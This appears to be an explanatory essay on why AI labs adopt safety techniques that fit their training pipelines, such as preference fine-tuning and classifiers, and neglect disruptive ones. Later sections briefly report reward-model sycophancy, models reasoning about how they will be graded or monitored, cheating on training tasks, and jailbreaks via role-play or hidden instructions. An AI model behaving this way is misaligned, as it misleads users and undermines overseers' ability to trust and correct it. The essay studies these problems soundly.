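# Why AI labs adopt safety techniques that fit their pipelines and neglect disruptive ones

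## What makes a safety technique sustaining or disruptive?

AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They routinely use only some of the many techniques for making a model safer. Within a few years, labs began training their models on judgments of which of two or more answers is better (preference fine-tuning) and running classifiers, smaller models that label inputs and outputs so that the lab can block harmful ones. Researchers have studied other ideas for at least as long, but these have had little effect on the models people use. For example, researchers have proposed that a lab should release a model only after a satisfactory examination of its internal workings, prove mathematically that the model has some property, or build the model on a safer design.

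Labs may adopt preference fine-tuning and classifiers because these fit the way they already work, and neglect other techniques because those would force them to reorganise. Management scholars make a similar distinction between sustaining and disruptive innovation. A simpler rival explanation is that the neglected techniques do not work well enough yet. Judging between the two explanations requires a definition of "fit" that does not depend on whether labs adopted the technique, and defining it that way requires some knowledge of how a lab makes a model.

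### The pipeline and the cost of repeating a stage

A lab's pipeline is the sequence of stages in which it makes and runs a model: pretraining, post-training, evaluation, release, and then filtering and monitoring while people use the model. Labs publish little about what each stage costs, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models. Although these are far smaller than the models labs sell, they go through the same training stages.

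Before pretraining, engineers choose the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections through which it processes text. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage and has learned a great deal but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining run of its larger model covered 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) and took about 9.5 days on 512 H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short additional stages, one to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering and one to teach the model to handle long documents, took two and a half days in total.

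Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate example answers, then fine-tuned it on preferences, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to hard prompts. The team ran each step several times with different settings, because theory gives little guidance on which will work, and still finished in about nine days. A single preference fine-tuning job used 64 chips for at most 18 hours, which comes to about $2,300 at the $2 per chip-hour the team assumes. The main pretraining run comes to nearly $2 million at the same price. The whole 56-day process cost $2.75 million, excluding the research needed to develop the recipe.

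The split was more lopsided for *EngGPT2* (2026), a cheaper model, with about 235,000 of its 250,000 GPU-hours going into pretraining and 4,000 into post-training. The labs spend much more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Starting over costs more than that one run. Developers spend most of their research computing on something other than the final run, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, and a change that makes old experiments uninformative means paying to run many of them again.

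Post-training is catching up, though. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in its experiments that the best share of the computing budget to spend on reinforcement learning rises as the budget grows. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and drew 18 months of gains from post-training alone. In that time, OpenAI had several chances to add a post-training safety technique to its flagship models, but none to add a pretraining one.

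The remaining stages involve little or no training. Evaluation produces evidence about what the model can do and how it might cause harm, and the lab publishes some of this evidence in a system card, the report that accompanies a model. Repeating a test usually takes hours or days. The release decision takes almost no computing but can involve a costly delay. Once the model is in use, filters and monitors check its inputs and outputs. Staff can change these on any working day without changing the model, but the lab pays to run them on every query.

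### Sustaining and disruptive innovation

The terms "sustaining" and "disruptive" come from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who wanted to know why well-managed companies lose their lead. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he studied makers of hard disk drives for the same reason geneticists study fruit flies, because generations are short and a researcher can watch the same kind of event many times.

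Established companies tended to bring a new disk drive to market first and keep their position when it offered more capacity or denser recording, which existing customers already wanted. Newcomers led when a new drive was small, light and rugged but no better on the familiar measures, and the established companies languished or failed. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) gives the definitions that grew out of this finding. A sustaining innovation improves a product on measures that mainstream customers already value. A disruptive innovation starts out worse on those measures but offers a new mix of qualities, such as a low price or convenience, that appeals to customers at the fringe of the market.

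*What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) classifies an advance of any size, even a major breakthrough, as sustaining if it helps a company sell more to its most profitable customers.

Christensen argues that competent companies pass over products that later ruin them because they depend on the people who supply their money. *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* (Christensen and Bower, 1996) models how customers' demands shape the way a firm divides its resources among new technologies. According to interviews with disk-drive managers, projects that promised high margins from large markets with known customers won funding, while projects for small, uncertain markets lost out, even where senior managers had asked for them. A disruptive product offers an established firm lower margins on something its present customers cannot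 use. The same product can look attractive to a newcomer, which has no such customers to please and fewer good investments to choose from.

That claim about funding carries over to AI labs fairly well, since labs also have paying customers and limited budgets, but much of the rest of Christensen's account does not. Safety techniques seldom start in a low-end market. Fringe customers bought small disk drives while the drives were still poor by the usual measures, and those purchases paid for improvements. A half-working method for inspecting a model's internals has no such buyers, so its progress depends on research budgets, including those of the labs whose pipelines it would disrupt. There is also no obvious counterpart to the end of Christensen's story, where the newcomer takes the market.

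Christensen also came to believe that an innovation is disruptive only relative to a particular firm. The internet was sustaining for catalogue retailers, who could use it to make money the way they already did, but disruptive for retailers with shops. By the same reasoning, an unusual architecture would be sustaining for a company that had built its whole pipeline around it. A safety technique can therefore be disruptive to a lab with the usual pipeline without being disruptive to every lab.

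Established firms can also reshape an innovation to fit their existing business. Christensen and colleagues give the example of RCA, which put transistors into its existing vacuum-tube markets while Sony sold transistor radios to teenagers. A lab does something similar when it turns interpretability, the study of a model's behaviour through its internal workings, into an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input instead of its text.

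### Changes to parts and changes to links

In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) draw a distinction that is closer than Christensen's to what happens inside a lab. They separate a product's components from its architecture, meaning the way the components link together. (In machine learning, the word refers more narrowly to the design of the neural network.) An innovation can change the core ideas behind the components, the links between them, both or neither. Most of their examples concern a company that makes large ceiling fans.

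| | Core design ideas stay | Core design ideas change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links between components stay** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor | Modular: a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone |
| **Links between components change** | Architectural: a portable fan, with much the same parts | Radical: central air conditioning |

Henderson and Clark were most interested in architectural innovation because it looks harmless. In the mid-1970s, competitors brought out copiers much smaller and more reliable than Xerox's. The new machines needed little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technologies itself. Xerox still took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product, and it lost half its market share in that time. This was partly because an organisation's communication channels develop around the old design and filter out signs of a new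 one.

The old design in such cases is what Henderson and Clark call a dominant design, a set of basic choices that engineers stop revisiting. Once petrol cars became standard, carmakers didn't reconsider steam for each new model. Large language models have something similar. Ettinger and colleagues kept the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, nearly all the settings of their previous model, and the same method of cutting text into tokens. They put much of their effort into data, evaluation and faster training.

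In this scheme, an output classifier is close to an incremental change because it adds one component at the end of the pipeline. A new neural-network architecture is closest to a radical change. An interpretability gate is a rule that a model may not be released unless an examination of its internals meets a stated standard. A lab with an interpretability team already examines model internals and makes release decisions, so only the link between the two is new. This makes the gate an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense, and it may look like a much smaller change than it is. Henderson and Clark add that their types are matters of degree, and the same is true when the types are applied to safety techniques.

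### Does disruption theory pass its own tests?

The theory is famous, but researchers have seldom tested it. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh did so in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015. They took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had presented as disruptions and questioned at least one expert on each, without mentioning disruption until the end of the conversation. They checked each case for four elements of the theory: established firms were steadily improving their products, the improvements exceeded what customers needed, the firms could have responded to the newcomer, and the firms floundered when they did not respond.

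The experts saw no meaningful path of steady improvement in 24 cases and no overshoot in 60. In 30 they doubted that the established firms could have responded, and in 29 those firms did not flounder. Only seven cases, or 9%, showed all four elements. The cases were the theory's own examples, though expert opinion is a soft measure and a theory can be useful without all four elements appearing in every case. King and Baatartogtokh conclude that managers should treat the theory as "a warning rather than a prediction".

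The 30 cases of firms that may have been unable to respond matter most for safety techniques. Christensen attributed their failures to customers and budgets, but national postal services, for instance, probably could not have beaten AOL at email whatever their managers had decided. Anyone who blames a lab's habits when it neglects a technique can make the same mistake if the lab could not have made the technique work.

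Christensen and colleagues complain that people now call any upheaval in an industry disruptive, and they define the term more narrowly. They do not count Uber's taxi service as disruptive, because it started with ordinary taxi customers and offered them something better. They describe disruption as a process that can take decades and need not succeed, so an aspiring disrupter that goes bankrupt does not count against the theory. This version of the theory is more precise than the popular one, but it is also harder to refute, because a case that goes wrong can be reclassified or put outside the theory's range.

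Better evidence comes from a study by Raynor, which Christensen and colleagues describe in their 2018 history. Researchers who did not know the outcomes read the business plans of 48 ventures inside the chip-maker Intel, classified each as sustaining or disruptive, and predicted which would survive. Their predictions did better than chance. The sample was small, and survival is a crude measure of market leadership, but the researchers were right to classify the ventures before looking at the results. Safety techniques also need to be classified before looking at whether labs adopted them, because defining "disruptive" as "whatever labs have not adopted" would not explain why labs neglect those techniques.

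### A test with four questions

Four questions sort the techniques without any reference to their popularity.

1. Which stage of the pipeline changes, and is it only one?
2. Must the lab retrain the model, and if so, from which stage?
3. How many teams must agree?
4. Can the technique stop a release?

A technique is sustaining if a lab can add it to one stage of its pipeline without changing the others. It is disruptive if it requires the lab to change the model's design, several stages of the pipeline, or who can stop a release. Answers to the third question are the least certain, because outsiders can only estimate how a lab divides its work, and they mainly show how much bargaining a change would need. For the fourth question, evidence that only informs the executives who already decide on releases does not count as a power to stop one.

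An output classifier, for example, checks a model's answer before the user sees it. It changes only the last stage of the pipeline. The lab has to train the classifier, but the main model stays as it is. The team that builds it must agree with the team that runs the model for customers, and product staff will want a say in how many harmless answers it blocks. Although the classifier can block individual answers, it can't stop a release. If anything, it makes release easier, because a lab may be willing to release a model with a filter when it would not release the same model without one. If the classifier works badly, staff can switch it off the same day.

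Suppose a lab wants a new neural-network architecture whose internals are easier to inspect. It can't add that to a finished model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows roughly how much work the change takes, although its purpose was efficiency, not safety. The team changed the architecture of the smaller Olmo 3 model and kept almost everything else. The training recipes mostly carried over, but the team still had to repeat pretraining, the midtraining that follows, and the extension to long documents, where it compared the old way of handling word positions with a new one and preferred the new. It then applied the old post-training recipe as a proof of concept. A lab would also have to repeat its safety evaluations, adapt the software that serves customers, and refit any activation probes, because a new network has new activations. Nearly every technical team would be involved. The architecture can't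 stop a release, but it is disruptive on the first three questions.

The other techniques are classified below. Interpretability and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property) each appear twice because their classification depends on how a lab uses them.

| Technique | Stage that changes | Retraining of the model | Teams that must agree | Can it stop a release? | Type |
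|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference fine-tuning | Post-training | Post-training only, which the lab repeats anyway | Mainly post-training | No | Sustaining |
| Classifier on inputs or outputs | Filtering in use | None | Safeguards, customer service systems | No | Sustaining |
| Activation probe | Monitoring in use | None, but each new model needs a refitted probe | Safeguards, customer service systems | No | Sustaining |
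| Interpretability as evidence in a system card | Evaluation | None | Interpretability, evaluation | No | Sustaining |
| Interpretability gate | Evaluation and release | None, unless the model fails | Interpretability, evaluation, product, executives | Yes | Disruptive |
| Formal verification of the software around a model | Systems that run the model | None | Software and security | Not normally | Sustaining |
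| Formal verification of the model itself | Model design, evaluation and possibly release | Probably from the start, if the design must make proof feasible | Most technical teams | Yes, if release requires the proof | Disruptive |
| Safer architecture | Pretraining and everything after it | From the start | Nearly all technical teams | No | Disruptive |

Whether a technique is disruptive is a separate question from how large its safety tax is, meaning the capability, money or time that a lab gives up by using it. A classifier is sustaining but still has a tax, because it uses computing on every query and blocks some harmless requests by mistake. A disruptive technique can in principle have a negative tax. *Olmo Hybrid* matched its predecessor's accuracy at predicting web text with 35% fewer training tokens. Once a lab had paid for the change, a safer architecture with the same advantage would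 save the lab money on every later training run.

The four questions measure how well a technique fits a lab's pipeline, not how much it improves safety. A filter that catches nothing dangerous would fit as easily as a good one. A disruptive new architecture may be no safer than the old one, in which case a lab is right to ignore it.

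## Why did preference fine-tuning become standard so quickly?

Preference fine-tuning began in 2017 with research on simulated robots and Atari games. Five years later OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and most people who have talked to an AI assistant have talked to a model trained this way. It is the best case for the idea that labs adopt what fits their pipelines, but the technique also made the product better, and either could explain why it spread.

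### Learning from comparisons

The original method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Good behaviour is easy to reward in a game that keeps score, but most tasks people want done have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. An engineer could write a rough formula for success, but the robot would often learn to satisfy it without making the egg people wanted. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, traced worries at the time about misaligned AI to the same difficulty.

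People who can't write the formula can usually tell which of two attempts is better. The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked them to pick the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the system did in training, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

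Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then the contractors ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs.

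The pairs go into training a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. An old statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way: only the gap between two players matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected:

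$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives a clear answer 2 points and a muddled one 1 point. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the clear answer is about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does prefer it and 1.31 if the rater prefers the muddled one. With a gap of 3 points, the prediction rises to 95%, and the loss is 0.05 if it is correct and 3.05 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes change the reward model most.

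In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones it was trained on. A language model that moves far enough away will find strange answers with high scores. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

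$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. OpenAI's default was 0.02. At that setting, an answer that scores 2 points and has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses only 0.06 points. With $\beta$ at 2, the same answer would lose about 6 points and end up at −4, so the model would stay close to where it began.

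### Removing the reward model and most of the raters

RLHF is fiddly to run. The lab has to train a reward model as well as the language model, and the language model must keep generating new answers throughout the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a little algebra makes most of this unnecessary. They started from a known result about the penalised score above. For any reward $r$, the model that does best on it is

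$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best model is the starting model with every answer made more or less likely according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopelessly expensive, and for that reason the formula had been of little practical use. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to express the reward in terms of the model:

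$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ and the probability that the starting model does. The loss is then

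$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not require a separate reward model, reinforcement learning or generating answers during training. The lab still needs the comparisons and a frozen copy of the starting model. In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), DPO did at least as well as RLHF. It also takes little enough computing power for very small projects to use. *Limite 1B* (2026) applied DPO to a model with about a billion parameters, using 140 updates of 128 comparisons each, or about 18,000 in total.

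Anthropic simplified a different part of the process, the collection of preference judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They had the model criticise each answer according to a written principle and rewrite it, sometimes several times, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI model judged which answer in each pair better followed one of the principles. The researchers used these judgments in training a reward model in the usual way.

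Constitutional AI replaced the human labels for harmlessness with around ten written principles, but kept the human labels for helpfulness. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human judgments, and a lab that changes its mind about what counts as harmful has to collect new ones. With a constitution, the lab can edit a sentence and have the model redo the comparisons. Bai and colleagues list saving this time among their reasons for developing the method.

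Both inventions are close to what Henderson and Clark call modular innovation. They replace a component inside post-training and leave the stages before and after it unchanged.

### From Atari to ChatGPT and after

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers moved preference fine-tuning from games to language, mostly to train models to summarise text. The InstructGPT paper followed in March 2022. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described Anthropic's version, in which researchers collected new human comparisons and retrained the model roughly every week. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. Anthropic began training its Claude models with a constitution in 2023. By early 2025, virtually all the major developers were using RLHF or its AI-feedback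 variant, according to *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an essay from the company AE Studio.

Preference fine-tuning has since become one part of a longer post-training process. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes developers of commercial systems repeating RLHF with new comparisons, test prompts and reward models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, and mentions that crowd workers still select preferred answers. The constitution has grown from a list of principles into a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible responses.

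OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts more weight on reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it answers, including about OpenAI's safety policies. A lot of that training doesn't need preferences, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, notes that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for such tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, uses RLHF in the last of its eight stages to improve open-ended answers that no program can check.

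### What OpenAI measured in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3 models of three sizes, calling the results InstructGPT, and asked raters to compare each model's answers with those of a common baseline. On this measure, the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the full-sized GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the raters compared the full-sized versions directly, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples to help it follow instructions.

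The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and many were instructions of the kind InstructGPT had trained on, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results hardly changed when the researchers used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, or brought in raters who had produced none of the training data. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

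Preference fine-tuning initially took very little computing compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second. Training the full-sized model on demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, which together is under 2% of the pretraining total. Labs now spend far more on post-training, so that proportion no longer holds.

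The method did have a safety tax, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". After RLHF, the model scored lower on several standard tests of language ability. Raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its starting point didn't solve the problem, even at 100 times the default. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning mostly worked, because the model kept training on text prediction while it learned to produce answers the raters preferred. The scores below are for the full-sized models with a few worked examples in the prompt.

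| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, some unanswerable (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Performance on translation and DROP recovered only partly, as did performance on SQuADv2 when the prompt contained no worked examples. The remedy also roughly doubled the time the reinforcement learning took, but the post-training team could apply it by itself, using text the lab already had.

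### The safety tax since then

Anthropic's results from the same spring were more encouraging. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that RLHF made small models considerably worse on standard tests. However, it improved their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no examples, and did not make them worse when it did. It also made models already trained on code better at programming. They concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment".

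Later measurements are less favorable, though most of them concern a narrower kind of training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found RLHF reduced ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tested, averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training worked best. In another experiment the survey covers, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more.

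*SAVeR²* (2026) gives the tax an exact definition for reasoning models. If $J(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0)$$

and there is a tax whenever $\Delta$ is negative. A model that solved 80% of a set of problems before safety training and 74% after it would have paid a tax of six points.

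Some of this loss may have little to do with safety. Developers often take their safety examples from another model, whose reasoning reads differently from that of the model they are training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote the examples to resemble the target model's own output before fine-tuning on them. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning with one safety dataset and 21.2% higher with another, and the model stayed about as safe. The further the examples were from the model's usual output, the more reasoning ability it lost. This is a correlation, but it suggests a fault in the data that a lab could fix.

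These experiments test imitation of safety examples more than preference fine-tuning, so they don't overturn the 2022 results. They also don't show how large the tax is for the leading labs' models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones, but this compares different finished products. Measuring the tax would require comparing Astra with the same model without its safety training.

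### Why adoption was easy

By 2022, OpenAI had a finished GPT-3 that many customers found hard to use, and it could apply RLHF to that existing model. If that failed, the company would have lost some computing time and contractors' wages, but it would still have had GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues mention an alternative, filtering harmful documents out of the pretraining data. Trying that on a full-sized model would have meant pretraining it again, which would have taken about 60 times as much computing as the reinforcement learning.

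Preference fine-tuning also brought benefits that the company was already tracking. OpenAI's raters judged answers to its own customers' prompts, so a better score meant a better product more or less directly. This makes it a clear example of what Christensen calls a sustaining innovation. No one had to argue for a safety benefit that would appear years later or go to someone else.

Preference fine-tuning also caught on because it took little compute to repeat. Anthropic's weekly retraining in 2022 would have been impractical with a technique that had to start from pretraining. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, relays OpenAI's statement that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had five major updates in roughly its first year. Each update was a chance to correct the previous one, and a technique tried that often will improve faster than one tried once per model generation.

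RLHF fit the pipeline partly because OpenAI's researchers were looking from the beginning for a method that a company would agree to use. Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," and they presented RLHF as good news because its tax was low.

### Was it ever a safety technique?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that RLHF's spread had little to do with safety. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that companies have always fine-tuned models on human data to make them work better for customers. AE Studio's essay, which is favourable to RLHF, argues that labs use it because they must to compete, and not necessarily because they care deeply about alignment. If so, RLHF would have spread even among companies with no interest in safety, and its success is a poor guide to how labs treat safety techniques.

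The InstructGPT results give this objection a good deal of support. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness even when a user asked for something harmful. The finished model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was no better without that request. It was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. OpenAI had mainly produced a model that followed instructions. Developers also tend to skip preference tuning where a program can check the answers, which suggests that they use it when it benefits them.

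Researchers developed RLHF because they were worried about misaligned AI, and OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT. A safety motive therefore explains why the method was ready in 2022. But this only partly answers the objection, which is about why the method then spread, and commercial motives may explain that.

Harmlessness training is a better test, because customers ask for it less than any other part of preference fine-tuning. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and found that the two conflict. A reward model trained on one did much worse than chance at predicting judgments about the other. Anthropic trained on both anyway. It still makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and uses them in some tests. It could presumably sell those versions, but it sells models with harmlessness training instead.

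Labs also have commercial reasons to train models to be harmless, since an assistant that helps plan a bank robbery is bad publicity. But harmlessness training brings in less money than helpfulness training, and labs adopted it nearly as fast. The most likely explanation is that it required almost nothing new. A lab that already had raters, a reward model and a reinforcement learning stage for its product could add harmlessness by including another set of comparisons. RLHF would probably have spread without any safety motive, but that motive probably took harmlessness training further, and labs could act on it easily because they already had the pipeline.

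### Known weaknesses

A reward model predicts what people approve of, which includes flattery. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it praised everything they wrote. OpenAI's post-mortem said the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this and other changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. Some testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI went ahead because the update had done well in trials with a small group of users. OpenAI later withdrew the update. Post-training is easy to change, which helped the company both make the mistake and undo it quickly.

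Models can also learn to tailor their behavior to whatever is grading them, a problem RLHF shares with other reinforcement learning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on cases where the model reasons in writing about how OpenAI will grade or monitor it. Anthropic reviewed its training data for similar signs, and for lying and cheating on training tasks.

Finally, the training is shallow enough that people can bypass it. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models, found that role-play and instructions hidden in other text still draw out harmful answers. It also found that later post-training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, as can distillation (training one model on another's output). OpenAI says that Astra resists such attacks much better than its predecessor, but the company also adds classifiers to the released product.

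## Why did classifiers and activation probes spread?

Labs check a model's inputs and outputs because safety training alone is not robust enough to prevent misuse, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. These checks leave the model unchanged, so they fit the pipeline even better than preference fine-tuning does. But fit doesn't fully explain their spread, since the early versions were expensive. Classifiers became more important once a lab could use them to sell a model it would otherwise have held back.

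### From written rules to a blocked answer

A classifier learns from examples of what to block and what to let through. Anthropic generates most of its examples from written rules, as *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes. The rules form a constitution, like the one Anthropic uses in preference fine-tuning, but they list kinds of content that are allowed or prohibited. They allow explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

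A model without harmlessness training writes requests and answers in every category. The researchers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). They also add ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

Anthropic's 2025 system trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If that estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lab can instead send the exchange to a more accurate classifier or hand the request to a weaker model.

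### How rare attacks limit the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones, which are far more common. Suppose a lab handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The catch rates and false-alarm rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | False-alarm rate | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful share of everything blocked |
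|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 2% | About 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 90 | 0.1% | About 1,000 | 8% |
| High | 60 | 0.01% | About 100 | 38% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If $h$ is the share of traffic that is harmful, $c$ the share of harmful exchanges the classifier catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{hc}{hc + (1-h)f}$$

With $h$ at one in 10,000, even a small $f$ is much larger than the numerator. At the middle threshold, eleven of every twelve blocked exchanges are harmless. Moving to the low threshold would catch nine more harmful exchanges but block about 19,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,100 for each additional harmful exchange caught.

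Setting a threshold requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for Google's Gemini models, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. In the example above, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 exchanges, while one percentage point of misses is a single exchange. Under this weighting, one missed attack therefore still counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, and the middle threshold would score best.

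Using two classifiers in sequence eases the trade-off. Suppose the first uses little computing and flags 5.5% of a million exchanges, including 98 of the 100 harmful ones. A better classifier then examines only those 55,000. If it catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it sees and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, the lab stops 93 harmful exchanges and about 550 harmless ones. The first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges because its false alarms use some computing but don't bother users.

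### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

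The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and ran automated tests on jailbreak attempts held out of its training. The model refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These are good results, but the human attackers had faced the prototype, so the strongest evidence of robustness came from a different system than the evidence that the extra refusals and computing were tolerable.

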